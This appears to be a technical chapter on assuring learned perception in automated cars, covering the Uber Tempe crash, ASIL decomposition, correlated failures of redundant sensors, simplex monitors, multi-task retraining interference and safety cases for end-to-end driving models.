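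The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking system, which Uber disabled whenever the car drove itself. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module could not prioritise between the systems if both sent commands. Disabling Volvo's system prevented these conflicts but removed a backup if Uber's system missed a pedestrian. In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, and the system was designed to protect pedestrians only at speeds up to 69 km/h, almost exactly the car's speed at the time.

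These choices reduced unwanted braking or interference, so a test that counted only false alarms would have scored the delay as an improvement. But together the choices left the operator as the main protection against a missed pedestrian. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before impact. Five months earlier, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one.

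The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre may be technically reasonable in an experimental system. But it criticised Uber for combining this suppression with a rule against braking to soften a crash, and for disabling Volvo's system without replacing all its capabilities.

A missing requirement also contributed to the crash, which Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite as a notable failure in specifying safety requirements. The design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators occasionally encountered them and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

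After the crash, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber removed the delay, kept an object's history when its classification changed, and allowed emergency braking to soften an impact. It also changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on priorities for braking commands, so that Volvo's system could remain active. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was testing only on a one-mile loop at speeds up to 40 km/h. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and started to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact. If these results are right, much of the conflict came from poor tracking, because better tracking reduced the need to suppress false alarms and gave the car more time to brake.

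### Remedies and their costs

Engineers can write conflicting requirements as a *joint acceptance region*, the set of combined results they would accept. For example, a component might have to miss at most 5% of pedestrians, produce at most one false braking command in 1,000 hours and respond within 0.2 seconds, all in the same configuration. That configuration includes the trained network, the threshold, the rule for consecutive frames, any anomaly detector and the hardware. Developers choose the settings using their own data and freeze them before the independent test.

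Testers must not keep adjusting the threshold until the component passes. An unsafe component with a 5% chance of passing by luck at each setting has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. Requiring a component to pass several tests also rejects more good components. A component with a 90% chance of passing each of four independent tests has only about a 66% chance of passing all four. Developers therefore need either a larger safety margin or more test data.

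When no setting satisfies every limit, engineers can give priority to the more severe hazard. In SMIRK, missing a pedestrian is more severe than ghost braking, but a driver can do far less about ghost braking, so severity alone is not enough to set the priority. Engineers would have to calculate the expected harm from each.

Such a calculation must also include how often each error can occur. If a car meets a pedestrian on a collision course once in 10,000 hours, a 1% miss rate leads to one missed pedestrian per million hours, while a 1% false-detection rate leads to 1,080 false detections every hour in the 30-frame example. Engineers must also decide how many rear-end collisions they would accept to prevent one pedestrian death, and they may be reluctant to put that number in a safety case. If no driver is watching the road, a missed pedestrian is no longer easy to control, and the priorities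 may be reversed.

A *context-dependent threshold* varies with the situation. Shahbeigi and Hawkins point out that missing a speed-limit sign is less dangerous on an empty highway than on a busy one. A car could also use a lower threshold for pedestrians near a school and a higher one on a motorway. Testers then need enough data for every context, including the transitions between them, and must show that the car identifies the context correctly. A wrong assumption about the context can be fatal. Uber's software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only if they were near a crosswalk, and the woman killed in Tempe was crossing elsewhere.

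Engineers can also move one of the requirements to another component. In SMIRK, the radar has to find an object first, so a false detection by the camera on an empty road can't make the car brake. The camera can therefore use a lower threshold than it would need if it worked alone, but engineers have to add the matching guarantee to the radar's contract and test it.

The same applies when the requirement moves to a person. Uber relied on its operator to respond to emergencies that the software would not handle. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react. But Uber rarely checked whether its operators were watching the road, and the car's alert came too late for anyone to stop.

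## Backup channels and monitors that are meant to be independent

When a learned component can't meet a requirement by itself, engineers usually split the requirement between two parts. They can add a second channel, such as a radar that brakes for pedestrians the camera has missed, so an accident happens only if both fail. Or they can add a monitor, usually conventional software, that checks the learned component while the car drives and overrides it when necessary. Each part then has an easier requirement to meet, as long as the two rarely fail together.

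### Dividing an integrity level

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, has a formal rule for this. It grades safety requirements by *Automotive Safety Integrity Level* (ASIL) from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. The grade depends on how severe the injuries could be (S1 to S3), how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters (E1 to E4) and how hard the hazard is to control (C1 to C3). If the three numbers add up to 10, the grade is ASIL D; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum gives QM, for "quality management", which means the manufacturer's ordinary quality processes are enough.

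Part 9 of the standard permits *ASIL decomposition*, in which engineers replace one requirement with two redundant ones, each with its own grade and each assigned to a different element.

| Original grade | Permitted divisions |
|---|---|
| D | C + A, B + B or D + QM |
| C | B + A or C + QM |
| B | A + A or B + QM |
| A | A + QM |

Each element must be able to satisfy the original requirement on its own. SMIRK's radar and camera would not qualify, because the car brakes only if both detect the pedestrian.

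The two elements must also be sufficiently independent, and engineers have to support this with an *analysis of dependent failures*, which looks for possible common-cause and cascading failures. Typical sources are heat, vibration, identical parts, common development tools, and a shared power supply, clock, data source or communication link. Engineers must remove each plausible cause, or show that the car detects its effects and reaches a safe state. Two copies of the same software are not normally independent enough, because they contain the same errors. After decomposition, some work must still meet the original grade, including the integration and testing of the combined elements.

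The standard sets no numerical limit on dependence, but engineers can calculate how much is acceptable for two detectors with measurable error rates.

### The effect of a small correlation

If each of two channels misses a pedestrian with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

A correlation of 0 means that the misses are unrelated, and 1 means that both channels always miss the same people. The first term is the joint miss rate under independence, and the second is the extra risk from dependence. For p = 0.001, the formula gives these values:

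| ρ | Probability that both miss | Share of the first channel's misses that the second repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 0.000002 | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.000011 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 0.0006 | 60% |

If two channels each miss one case in a thousand, a correlation of 0.1 between their misses makes a joint miss about a hundred times more likely than it would be if they were independent. When the correlation ρ is much larger than each channel's miss rate p, the joint miss rate is roughly ρp, so halving each channel's miss rate halves the joint rate instead of quartering it.

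Channels can be correlated even if neither affects the other. Suppose that 1 in 100 encounters takes place in fog, where each channel independently misses 1 pedestrian in 10, and that neither misses anyone in clear weather. Each channel then misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 overall. Both miss the same pedestrian 1 time in 100 in fog, or 1 in 10,000 overall, which is the joint rate in the table for a correlation of 0.1. Fog causes all of this correlation, so excluding fog from the operational design domain would remove it.

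Channels with different weaknesses fail together less often. If a camera failed only in fog and a radar only in tunnels, they would fail together only in a foggy tunnel. Using channels that fail in different situations therefore matters more than using different technology.

A *beta-binomial* model can represent varying difficulty by letting the error probability change from one situation to the next. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a review of validation methods, contrasts it with the simpler binomial model, which assumes that sensor errors are independent.

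### What happens to the saving in tests

Redundancy is attractive largely because it could reduce testing. To show with 95% confidence that two channels together miss at most one pedestrian in a million, testers need about three million encounters without a joint miss. If the channels are independent, testers need only show that each misses at most one in 1,000, which takes about 3,700 encounters per channel without a miss.

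Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, apply this reasoning to road deaths. German traffic in 2019 caused about one death per 250 million kilometres. In their most favourable scenario, automated cars must be ten times safer, and perception may account for half of the remaining risk, which allows one fatal perception failure per 5 billion kilometres. They count the test data in labelled video frames, one every ten metres. Converted to distance, their results are:

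| What testers have to show | Test distance needed |
|---|---|
| The whole system meets the target | 15 billion km |
| Each of two independent channels meets its share | 520,000 km |
| Each of three independent channels meets its share | 15,000 km |
| Each of two channels with a correlation of 0.01 meets its share | 370 million km |

A correlation of 0.01 between two channels multiplies the driving needed to test them by about 700. By the same calculation, if the correlation exceeds about 0.4 and each channel needs its own test data, testing the channels separately takes more driving than testing the whole system.

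Measuring the correlation between the channels first doesn't reduce the amount of testing needed. In the one-in-a-million example, testers would have to show that the second channel repeats at most 1 in 1,000 of the first channel's misses. That takes about 3,000 misses by the first channel. Since it misses one pedestrian in 1,000, testers need about three million encounters to collect them, as many as they would need to test the pair directly. Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same conclusion for the general case.

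Relatively few tests can still expose strong dependence. If one channel misses 30 times and the other misses none of the same encounters, testers can conclude that the second repeats at most about one in ten of the first's misses. Collecting those 30 misses takes around 30,000 encounters. The rest of the claim has to be supported by an argument about the design, so an assessor who sees low test targets for each channel should read the analysis of dependent failures before the test results.

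### Measured correlations between networks

Gottschalk and colleagues also measured how often neural networks make the same mistakes. They trained pairs of small networks on two public image datasets, using handwritten letters from EMNIST and photographs of animals and vehicles from CIFAR10. They varied whether the two networks had the same training images, architecture and method of setting the initial weights, and ran each of the eight combinations ten times.

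| Training images | Correlation of errors, letters | Correlation of errors, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.71 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Different | 0.57–0.58 | 0.65–0.66 |

Changing the architecture or the initial weights had almost no effect on the correlation between the networks' errors. Training them on separate images reduced it, but the networks were also less accurate, each misreading about 10% of the letters. At a correlation of 0.58, the formula implies that both networks misread the same letter 6.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% if their errors were independent.

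Adding more networks did not solve the problem. With five conventionally trained networks, all five were wrong on about 4% of the letters. Each was wrong on about 9%, so if their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong on roughly six letters in a million.

The networks were especially likely to share errors on images they classified more confidently. When Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the letters by how confident the two networks were, the correlation in the more confident half was at least 0.96 in every combination. A monitor that intervenes when two networks disagree, or when either reports low confidence, would miss most of these errors.

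Training the networks to make different mistakes had limited success. A mild version of this training raised the accuracy of the pair's combined answer by almost one percentage point, from 93.5%. A stronger version reduced the correlation to below 0.3, but the average accuracy of the individual networks fell from 91% to 72%.

Giving the networks different inputs helped more. In another experiment, five networks each viewed a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, as a crude substitute for different sensors. The average correlation fell to about 0.25, but all five were still wrong together on about 3% of the digits. That is about thirty times the rate expected from their individual error rates if their errors were independent.

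These are toy problems, and the networks make far more errors than a braking system could tolerate. Gottschalk and colleagues caution that the results don't transfer directly to cameras, laser scanners and radars, which differ from one another physically much more than two views of a digit do, so the experiments don't establish that a real camera and radar have a correlation of 0.25. But they do rule out the common shortcut of inferring independence from two suppliers' use of different architectures. Engineers would learn more from comparing the training data, including the labelling instructions. If both suppliers label a cyclist waiting at a traffic light as a pedestrian, both networks may learn the same error.

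### Causes that reach several sensors

Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, classify the faults of cameras, laser scanners and radars by their origin. Their five categories are hardware, environment, calibration, software and "synergistic" faults, in which several causes interact. The list is a useful starting point for an analysis of dependent failures, because it identifies the sensors that each fault can affect. These are some of the entries that apply to all three types:

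| Category | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Rain, snow, ice, dust or smoke | Weaker signals, false returns |
| Environment | Mud or insects on the protective cover | Blind spots |
| Calibration | Vibration shifts the sensors relative to one another | Positions no longer match |
| Software | Wrong time stamps | Measurements from different moments get combined |
| Software | A driver or data link crashes | No data |

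Calibration and timing faults are easy to overlook because each sensor can still pass its own test. If a camera is turned by one degree, it places an object 50 metres away almost 90 centimetres to the side. If its time stamps are wrong by a tenth of a second, a car at 70 km/h moves 1.9 metres in that time. Software that accepts a pedestrian only when the camera and radar positions agree to within half a metre may then reject a person whom both sensors have detected.

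Possenti and colleagues point out that sensor fusion can also mask a degraded sensor without identifying it. If two independent channels each have a miss rate of one in a thousand, their joint miss rate is one in a million. If one of them is dead for 1% of the time and nobody notices, the joint rate rises to about 11 in a million.

The taxonomy also shows why an analysis limited to malfunctions is too narrow. Possenti and colleagues assign hardware, calibration and software faults to ISO 26262. Rain and fog fall under ISO 21448, a companion standard for hazards that arise even when nothing is broken. A team that considers only broken parts could declare a camera and a laser scanner independent even though fog impairs both.

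A shared cause can lie outside the sensors. In an example by Werling and colleagues, a car that has trouble steering falls back on braking, but if ice caused the trouble, it also makes braking less effective. Werling and colleagues suggest *Bayesian networks* for such cases. Engineers draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to everything it directly influences, then estimate only those relationships, because there is rarely enough data to estimate all the joint probabilities.

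Possenti and colleagues published a toolkit with 94 routines that add faults to recorded sensor data at four levels of severity. Testers could use it to apply the same rain or timing error to both channels and count how often both miss. Such a test measures what happens when the fault occurs, but not how often it occurs on the road.

### A verified layer that guards the model

In a *simplex architecture*, a high-performance component that nobody can fully verify runs the system, and a simpler, verified component takes over when the system approaches an unsafe state. Lui Sha introduced this design for use in control software. Perception Simplex, a later version for cars, pairs learned perception with a conventional obstacle detector that groups laser measurements by their geometry.

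The detector is guaranteed to find every obstacle of height y at distance x if y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the laser scanner and the algorithm. With illustrative values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.1 metres, the guarantee covers anything at least 70 centimetres high within 60 metres, but covers a person lying on the road, 30 centimetres high, only within 20 metres. If the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s², it can stop within 60 metres from 98 km/h, but within 20 metres only from 52 km/h. The maximum safe speed therefore depends on the smallest obstacle that engineers want the guarantee to cover.

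This guarantee holds even if the learned component is inaccurate. Developers can retrain that component without repeating the proof, which is the best argument for this kind of monitor. But the monitor cannot tell a parked lorry beside the lane from one in the lane, so it may stop the car for either.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce such needless stops by letting the two layers exchange information. When the safety layer rejects a planned movement, it sends the obstacle's location to the learned layer and requests a new plan. It checks the new plan too, and brakes only if that plan is also unsafe. This cannot weaken the guarantee, because the car either carries out a movement that has passed the safety layer's check or performs the verified braking.

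It is more delicate to send information the other way, from the learned layer to the safety layer. Bansal and colleagues draw the software functions as a graph with arrows for the flow of information, and distinguish three cases:

- The safety layer may use a learned function that has no path to or from the obstacle detector it guards, such as lane detection.
- It may not use a function that feeds the guarded detector. If a learned filter deletes a pedestrian from the laser data along with the raindrops, both the detector and the safety layer lose the person.
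- Bansal and colleagues also exclude functions that depend on the detector's output, because these would create a feedback loop that their analysis does not cover.

They prove that with lane detection as an input, the safety layer still prevents a collision when the learned obstacle detector fails, provided that lane detection is correct. If both fail, the risk rises. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error leads directly to an unsafe movement, f₂ the same for an obstacle error, and f₃ the probability that a lane error misleads the safety layer. When both functions fail, the probability of an unsafe movement is:

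| Design | Formula | With f₁ = 0.3, f₂ = 0.8, f₃ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 86% |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 30% |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 58% |

The values for f₁ to f₃ are illustrative. Bansal and colleagues describe the extra risk as marginal and say that neither design's formal guarantee covers it. Whether it is marginal depends on how often both functions fail together, which the proof does not establish.

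The theorem's definition of independence requires that neither function feed the other, but allows both to use the same sensors. In the experiments, both functions come from one end-to-end model. A dirty lens could therefore corrupt lane detection and obstacle detection at the same time, although the graph shows them as independent. If each fails in 0.1% of encounters with a correlation of 0.1, both fail in 1 encounter in 10,000, compared with 1 in a million if their failures were statistically independent. A safety case that uses this theorem still needs an analysis of dependent failures for the two functions.

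### Needless interventions

Bansal and colleagues tested the designs in simulation by making the learned layer ignore a stationary obstacle, with ten runs for each case. When the obstacle stood in the car's lane, the learned layer alone hit it every time, and both simplex designs stopped every time. When it stood in the next lane, no car hit it, but the designs differed in how often they finished the route:

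| Design | Routes completed |
|---|---|
| Learned layer alone | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 7 of 10 |

In a separate simulation where the planner could respond to the safety layer's warnings, the car completed 29 of 39 routes past an obstacle in its own lane.

These results show how much lane information can reduce unnecessary braking, but not the risk of relying on it, because Bansal and colleagues assumed correct lane detection, working sensors and stationary obstacles, and the roads had no other traffic. A fair test would also include lane errors that place a real obstacle in the wrong lane.

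Other traffic would also make needless stops more dangerous. If a learned detector misses a dangerous obstacle once in 100,000 hours, and its monitor brakes needlessly once in 1,000 hours, there are 100 needless stops for every useful one. If more than one in a hundred needless stops causes an equally serious crash, the monitor makes the car more dangerous.

Engineers face the same conflict when they combine two channels. If either channel can trigger the brakes, the car misses few pedestrians, but it brakes needlessly whenever either channel raises a false alarm. If both have to agree, needless braking becomes rare, but the car misses a pedestrian whenever either channel does. Using three channels and braking when at least two agree reduces both kinds of error, as long as the channels fail independently.

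A monitor can prevent only the failures it can observe. A geometric detector cannot read a red traffic light or recognise that a child at the kerb is about to run. The taxiing aircraft's monitor receives only the network's estimates, so it accepts any wrong estimate that looks plausible. SMIRK's anomaly detector receives the same camera image as the network it checks, so neither can detect a pedestrian hidden by glare.

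Physical interference can also make a backup unusable, as happened with the conflicting radars in Uber's test car, so a monitor that works well on its own may never run in the finished car.

### Hazards from components without a rating

The division D + QM seems ideal for machine learning because the conventional monitor must meet the full ASIL D requirement and the network gets no integrity level. A component can also be labelled QM from the start if the hazard analysis finds a low enough risk. In either case, the developers of the QM component may conclude that it is irrelevant to safety.

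*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), written by engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, argues that this conclusion is wrong. It examines a car that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A learned perception component determines whether the car is on a suitable road, and it may wrongly offer the feature on a similar-looking road beside a motorway. If the driver accepts, the car could follow a badly calculated path out of its lane and hit another vehicle.

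Under ISO 26262, they rate this hazard S2, E2 and C2, which add up to 6 and give a grade of QM. They also reason that the driver is responsible for activating the feature only where it is safe. The low grade depends partly on how rarely the situation occurs. With the same severity and controllability but the highest exposure, E4, the grade would be ASIL B. ISO 21448 still requires further analysis of the scenario's remaining risk, because the hazard can injure someone and is not controllable in general.

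Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the remaining risk is too high instead of calculating it, so their example illustrates a gap between the standards but does not show how large the risk is. Their point still holds, because a QM label limits the rigour that ISO 26262 requires against malfunctions and is not evidence that a network working as designed will recognise the road correctly.

They then derive requirements for the component, two of which differ greatly in strictness. It must classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time, and it must make at most one false classification in ten hours. It must also calculate its confidence at least five times a second. If it classifies the road five times a second too, 99% accuracy permits 1,800 errors in ten hours. The limit of one error in ten hours corresponds to 99.9994% accuracy, and only that requirement offers real protection.

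The component must also combine at least three independent sources, including satellite positioning, camera and radar, which again requires evidence that they are independent. A road that resembles a motorway may have the same lane markings and guard rails, so camera and radar could both misidentify it. Satellite positioning alone would then have to distinguish two parallel roads, and the component must tolerate position errors of five metres.

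## Functions that share one network, and models with no internal boundaries

Two functions can appear as separate boxes on a design diagram and still be outputs of the same neural network. In the experiments with Synergistic Simplex, for example, lane detection and obstacle detection came from one model. Developers build perception systems this way to save computing power, but retraining the network for one function can change the others.

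### One backbone, several outputs

*RMT-PPAD* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical shared network, which finds vehicles, the drivable area and lane lines in a single camera image. A large shared part, the *backbone*, converts the image into *features*, numbers that describe shapes and textures at each position. Smaller output networks, often called *heads*, turn the features into answers. The network processes 32.6 images per second on a desktop graphics card, just enough for a camera that delivers 30. Three separate networks of the same speed, run one after another, would process about 11 images per second.

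Suppose a car's network has heads for pedestrians, lanes and signs, and its developers retrain it with new images of pedestrians at night:

1. The training software compares the pedestrian head's output with the label and calculates how much each weight in the network contributed to the error.
2. It adjusts the weights in the pedestrian head and in the backbone.
3. The backbone now produces different features for every image, including images without pedestrians.
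4. The lane head's own weights are unchanged, but it receives features that it never met in training and may put the lane in a different place.

The size of this effect depends on the gradients. The *gradient* of an error is the direction in which a change in the weights increases that error fastest. Let g₁ be the gradient of the pedestrian error and g₂ that of the lane error, both with respect to the shared weights. A small training step of size η that reduces the pedestrian error changes the lane error by about

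−η (g₁ · g₂)

If the gradients point in similar directions, the lane error falls too. If they point in opposing directions, it rises.

Joint training minimises the sum of the errors. At the minimum, their gradients cancel, so g₁ = −g₂. Unless both gradients are zero, any further training step on the pedestrian error alone increases the lane error. Real training stops short of an exact minimum, and the formula applies only to small steps and the training images. But it explains why developers can't expect extra training for one function to leave the others unchanged.

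Conventional safeguards don't prevent this. Engineers usually obtain freedom from interference by partitioning memory, so that the pedestrian software can't overwrite the lane software's data, and processor time, so that it can't delay the lane software. These partitions operate while the car is driving, but the retraining took place earlier, on the developers' computers. In the car, the lane head reads exactly the features it is meant to read.

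Developers can instead freeze the backbone and retrain only the pedestrian head. The lane head then gives the same output as before for every image, so its test results remain valid. Developers can easily check this by running both versions on the same images and confirming that the lane outputs are identical. If they differ, some layers may have kept updating their running averages during training, or the software that compresses the network for the car may have rounded the shared weights differently.

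Freezing the backbone limits the pedestrian head to the features the backbone already extracts. If the backbone produces the same features for an e-scooter rider as for a cyclist, retraining the head won't enable it to tell them apart. The developers then have to unfreeze the backbone and retest every function, or add a second backbone, which requires more computing.

A partial freeze is also possible. *FISHER* (2026) describes a network that identifies aquatic species and blocks training signals at the boundaries between tasks, so that the classification task can't directly alter the features used to outline the animal. With the block in place, the two tasks' gradients mostly agreed, whereas they repeatedly pointed in opposing directions without it. But the tasks still train the backbone jointly, so the block reduces interference without ruling it out.

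### Measured interference

Wang and colleagues trained versions of their network to perform either one function or several at once, using 10,000 images from the driving dataset BDD100K, and tested each version on 2,000 others. All scores are percentages, and higher is better.

| Trained for | Vehicles (average precision) | Drivable area (overlap) | Lane lines (overlap) | Lane pixels found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
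| One function at a time | 77.5 | 91.0 | 53.2 | 85.3 |
| Drivable area and lanes | – | 91.3 | 53.3 | 85.4 |
| All three | 76.9 | 91.0 | 52.4 | 83.6 |
| All three, with adapters | 78.3 | 91.3 | 52.7 | 84.1 |

Adding vehicle detection hurt the lane function most, raising the share of lane pixels the network missed from 14.7% to 16.4%. The two road functions seem to have helped each other slightly when trained without vehicle detection. The adapters in the last row are small modules that let each head mix the shared features with some of its own. With them, the shared network detected vehicles better than the network trained for vehicles alone, but it still detected lanes worse than the network trained for lanes alone.

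The differences are small, and Wang and colleagues give one figure per setting without the spread between repeated training runs, so gaps of a few tenths may be due to chance. An average also doesn't show whether the extra misses are brief enough for a lane tracker to bridge.

Researchers often measure conflict between two tasks by the cosine of the angle between their gradients, which is negative when the gradients oppose each other. This measure is useful for diagnosis but is weak evidence for a safety case, because a value near zero doesn't establish that two functions don't interfere with each other. In *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025), a shared network performed worse on all its tasks even though the gradients were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.0002 for one pair. Developers are still trying to reduce such conflicts. *UV-M3TL* (2026), for example,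 describes a driver-assistance network that changes the weight of each task during training.

### Updates that fix some errors and cause others

Retraining can also introduce errors in the function it was supposed to improve. A *negative flip* is an input that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) measured negative flips in image classifiers that were taught new categories. The table, recalculated from the paper's percentages, shows what happened to images from the old categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

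| Per 10,000 images | Errors before | Errors fixed | New errors | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 2,555 | 630 | 915 | 2,840 |
| Retraining with their method | 2,555 | 696 | 609 | 2,468 |
| Ordinary retraining, more accurate new model | 2,555 | 937 | 614 | 2,232 |

In the last row, the error rate fell by more than three percentage points, but the new model misclassified 614 images that the old one had classified correctly. These made up over a quarter of the new model's errors. In the first row, adding categories made the classifier worse on the original categories.

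Ricci and colleagues attribute many of these flips to shrinking margins. The more categories a classifier has to separate, the closer their boundaries lie, so a small shift can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Their method trains the new model to keep wider margins for the old categories and to imitate the correct answers of both the old model and another newly trained one. This cut new errors by a third, but 6% of images still flipped.

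The change in the average doesn't show how many cases flipped. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) gives an example of two updates with the same net effect, where one breaks one case in ten and the other breaks three. Flips are also hard to predict. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined signals that might identify them in language models and found none that works universally.

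Developers therefore have to keep the old version's result for every test case, run the new version on the same cases and list the flips. An assessor who compares flip rates should check the denominator. Ricci and colleagues divide by all images, which gives 6.1% for the last row of the table. The language-model paper divides by the cases the old model got right, which would give 8.2% for the same row.

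Even a complete list covers only the cases in the test set. To show with 95% confidence that an update breaks fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the encounters that the old version handled, testers need about 30,000 such encounters without a flip. For a shared network, they need this evidence for each function.

### Data, labels and pretrained models as common causes

Functions that run in separate networks can also fail together if their developers used the same data. Gottschalk and colleagues found that networks trained on the same images made strongly correlated errors. Shared labels can also cause correlated errors, and can hide them, because testers use the labels to decide what counts as an error.

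Wang and colleagues found such a problem in BDD100K. Several earlier teams had used the same lane-line labels, which were eight pixels wide in the training images but only about two in the test images. A network that had learned its task perfectly would therefore draw lines too wide for the test, and in one sample image its overlap score would be only 37%.

The mismatch could also reverse a comparison between two networks. On the same image, the network that traced the lanes more completely scored 23%, and the other scored 26%. With test labels as wide as the training labels, the first scored 59% and the second 51%. (These percentages are recalculated from the published pixel counts.) A team that used the original labels to choose between the two would have picked the worse one.

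Several of the earlier teams also reported a lane "accuracy" that counts the lane pixels found but ignores false ones. By that measure, the eight-pixel answer scores 100% against the two-pixel labels, and so would a network that marked the entire road as lane line.

*Pretrained models* are networks that someone else has trained on a large collection of data and that developers then adapt. If a camera network and its monitor start from the same pretrained model, both may inherit its blind spots, even if different suppliers adapt them with different images. An analysis of dependent failures should therefore list the origin of each network's images, labelling instructions and initial weights, none of which appear in a diagram of the car's hardware.

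### Models with nowhere to put a requirement

A network with a shared backbone still has separate outputs that testers can measure, but an *end-to-end model* may have only one, because it turns sensor data directly into steering and braking or a planned path. The stop-sign requirement SR1 requires the detector to find a sign in 95% of frames, but such a model has no output that reports a sign. Engineers can still require the car to stop at the sign, but that is a requirement on the whole system. The assume-guarantee rule doesn't help either, because the model has no defined interface between perception and planning where the assumption A could apply.

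Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues (2025), in *HySAFE-AI*, tried to apply two standard methods of safety analysis to models of this kind. In a *failure mode and effects analysis*, engineers list how each part can fail and what would follow. In a *fault tree analysis*, they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Pitale and colleagues, who work at the chipmaker NVIDIA, identify three obstacles:

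- Both methods treat a part as either working or failed, but errors in a large network are gradual, statistical deviations spread over many internal values.
- Both assume that engineers can trace causes to effects, which is impossible when millions of parameters interact.
- Both assume stable behaviour, but the model's behaviour depends on the preceding inputs and on the surroundings.

In an ordinary fault tree, the whole model would be a single box. Pitale and colleagues open the box by assuming that engineers know the model's internal architecture. They constructed a reference design from two published driving models, GAIA-2 and GenAD, and examined its parts one by one. For each failure, they scored severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplied the three scores. These are four of their eight entries:

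| Part | Failure | Severity × frequency × detection | Score | Score with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed image-refining stage | Imagines pedestrians on a motorway | 9 × 7 × 4 | 252 | 63 |
| Stage that tracks changes over time | Mispredicts other vehicles in heavy snow | 9 × 7 × 4 | 252 | 63 |
| Training data | Contains no e-scooters or new kinds of bicycle | 9 × 6 × 4 | 216 | 54 |
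| Path planner | Plans a 90-degree turn at motorway speed | 10 × 5 × 3 | 150 | 50 |

The safeguards include a monitor for unfamiliar inputs and uncertain predictions, checks that reject physically impossible paths, and a selector that chooses the path with the highest confidence among those that pass both. With these safeguards, an accident in the fault tree requires at least two failures instead of one.

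The list of failures is helpful, but the lower scores are not evidence that the safeguards work. The original scores are expert judgments, and the improvement comes entirely from the detection score, which falls to 1, the best possible value, in all eight entries. Pitale and colleagues report no test that would justify this drop. A monitor that relies on the model's uncertainty will also miss confident errors. The extra checks take computing time, which Pitale and colleagues acknowledge may delay the car's reactions.

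The analysis also doesn't produce requirements that a tester could check for each part separately. The image-refining stage passes on a compressed set of numbers that has no meaning outside the model, so engineers can call that output wrong only if something goes wrong at a later point.

### Splitting the safety case by development phase

Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, divide the work of building the car rather than dividing the car's functions. They apply their framework to AV2.0, the driving system of the British company Wayve, in which a single network performs all driving tasks. One author works at Wayve.

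The top claim, that the vehicle is acceptably safe, splits into three development phases: setting requirements, testing, and monitoring after release. These contain 15 stages, such as test planning and incident handling. Each stage splits into five factors: people, tools, methods, materials (such as datasets and test results) and organisational environment. Each factor needs one claim that it is adequate and another that someone has measured this properly, so a full safety case has at least 150 parts.

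This structure suits an end-to-end model because it doesn't depend on what is inside the network. It also makes topics such as who checks the test equipment harder to forget. But most of the 150 claims are about how well people worked. The three parts that Chen and colleagues present cover requirement documents, the qualifications of testers and monitoring procedures. For the test manager, the evidence is a résumé and a report confirming that they are suitably qualified. A competent team can follow good procedures and still produce a car that fails to detect pedestrians. The claim that the car is safe has to draw on the results of driving tests, and no division into phases reduces the number of tests needed.

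### Eight autopilots

Testers of a whole car can't try every situation, so they often test the hardest ones and assume the car can also handle easier ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) checks this assumption in simulation for eight openly available autopilots. Four are modular, with separate perception and planning (Apollo, Autoware, Carla and LGSVL), and four are end-to-end models (InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive).

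In each test, the car had to merge, change lanes or cross a junction while another vehicle approached at the speed limit and a third stood still beyond the conflict point. The test becomes easier as either vehicle is moved further away, because every manoeuvre that was safe before remains safe. A *rational* autopilot that passes one test should therefore pass all easier versions of it. Li, Sifakis and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure:

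- In a transition failure, the autopilot misjudges a close case, usually by going when it doesn't have enough time.
- In an irrational safety failure, it passes a hard test but fails an easier one.
- In irrational overcaution, it waits although it has already managed a harder version of the test.
- In an overall failure, it can't handle the situation however much room it has.

All eight systems had transition failures. At junctions with yield signs, these occurred in 48% to 61% of tests of the modular systems and 60% to 72% of tests of three of the four end-to-end systems. The fourth, LMDrive, had overall failures there. The end-to-end systems did fairly well when merging, with failure rates of 2.5% to 9.5%, compared with 0.8% to 31.5% for the modular systems.

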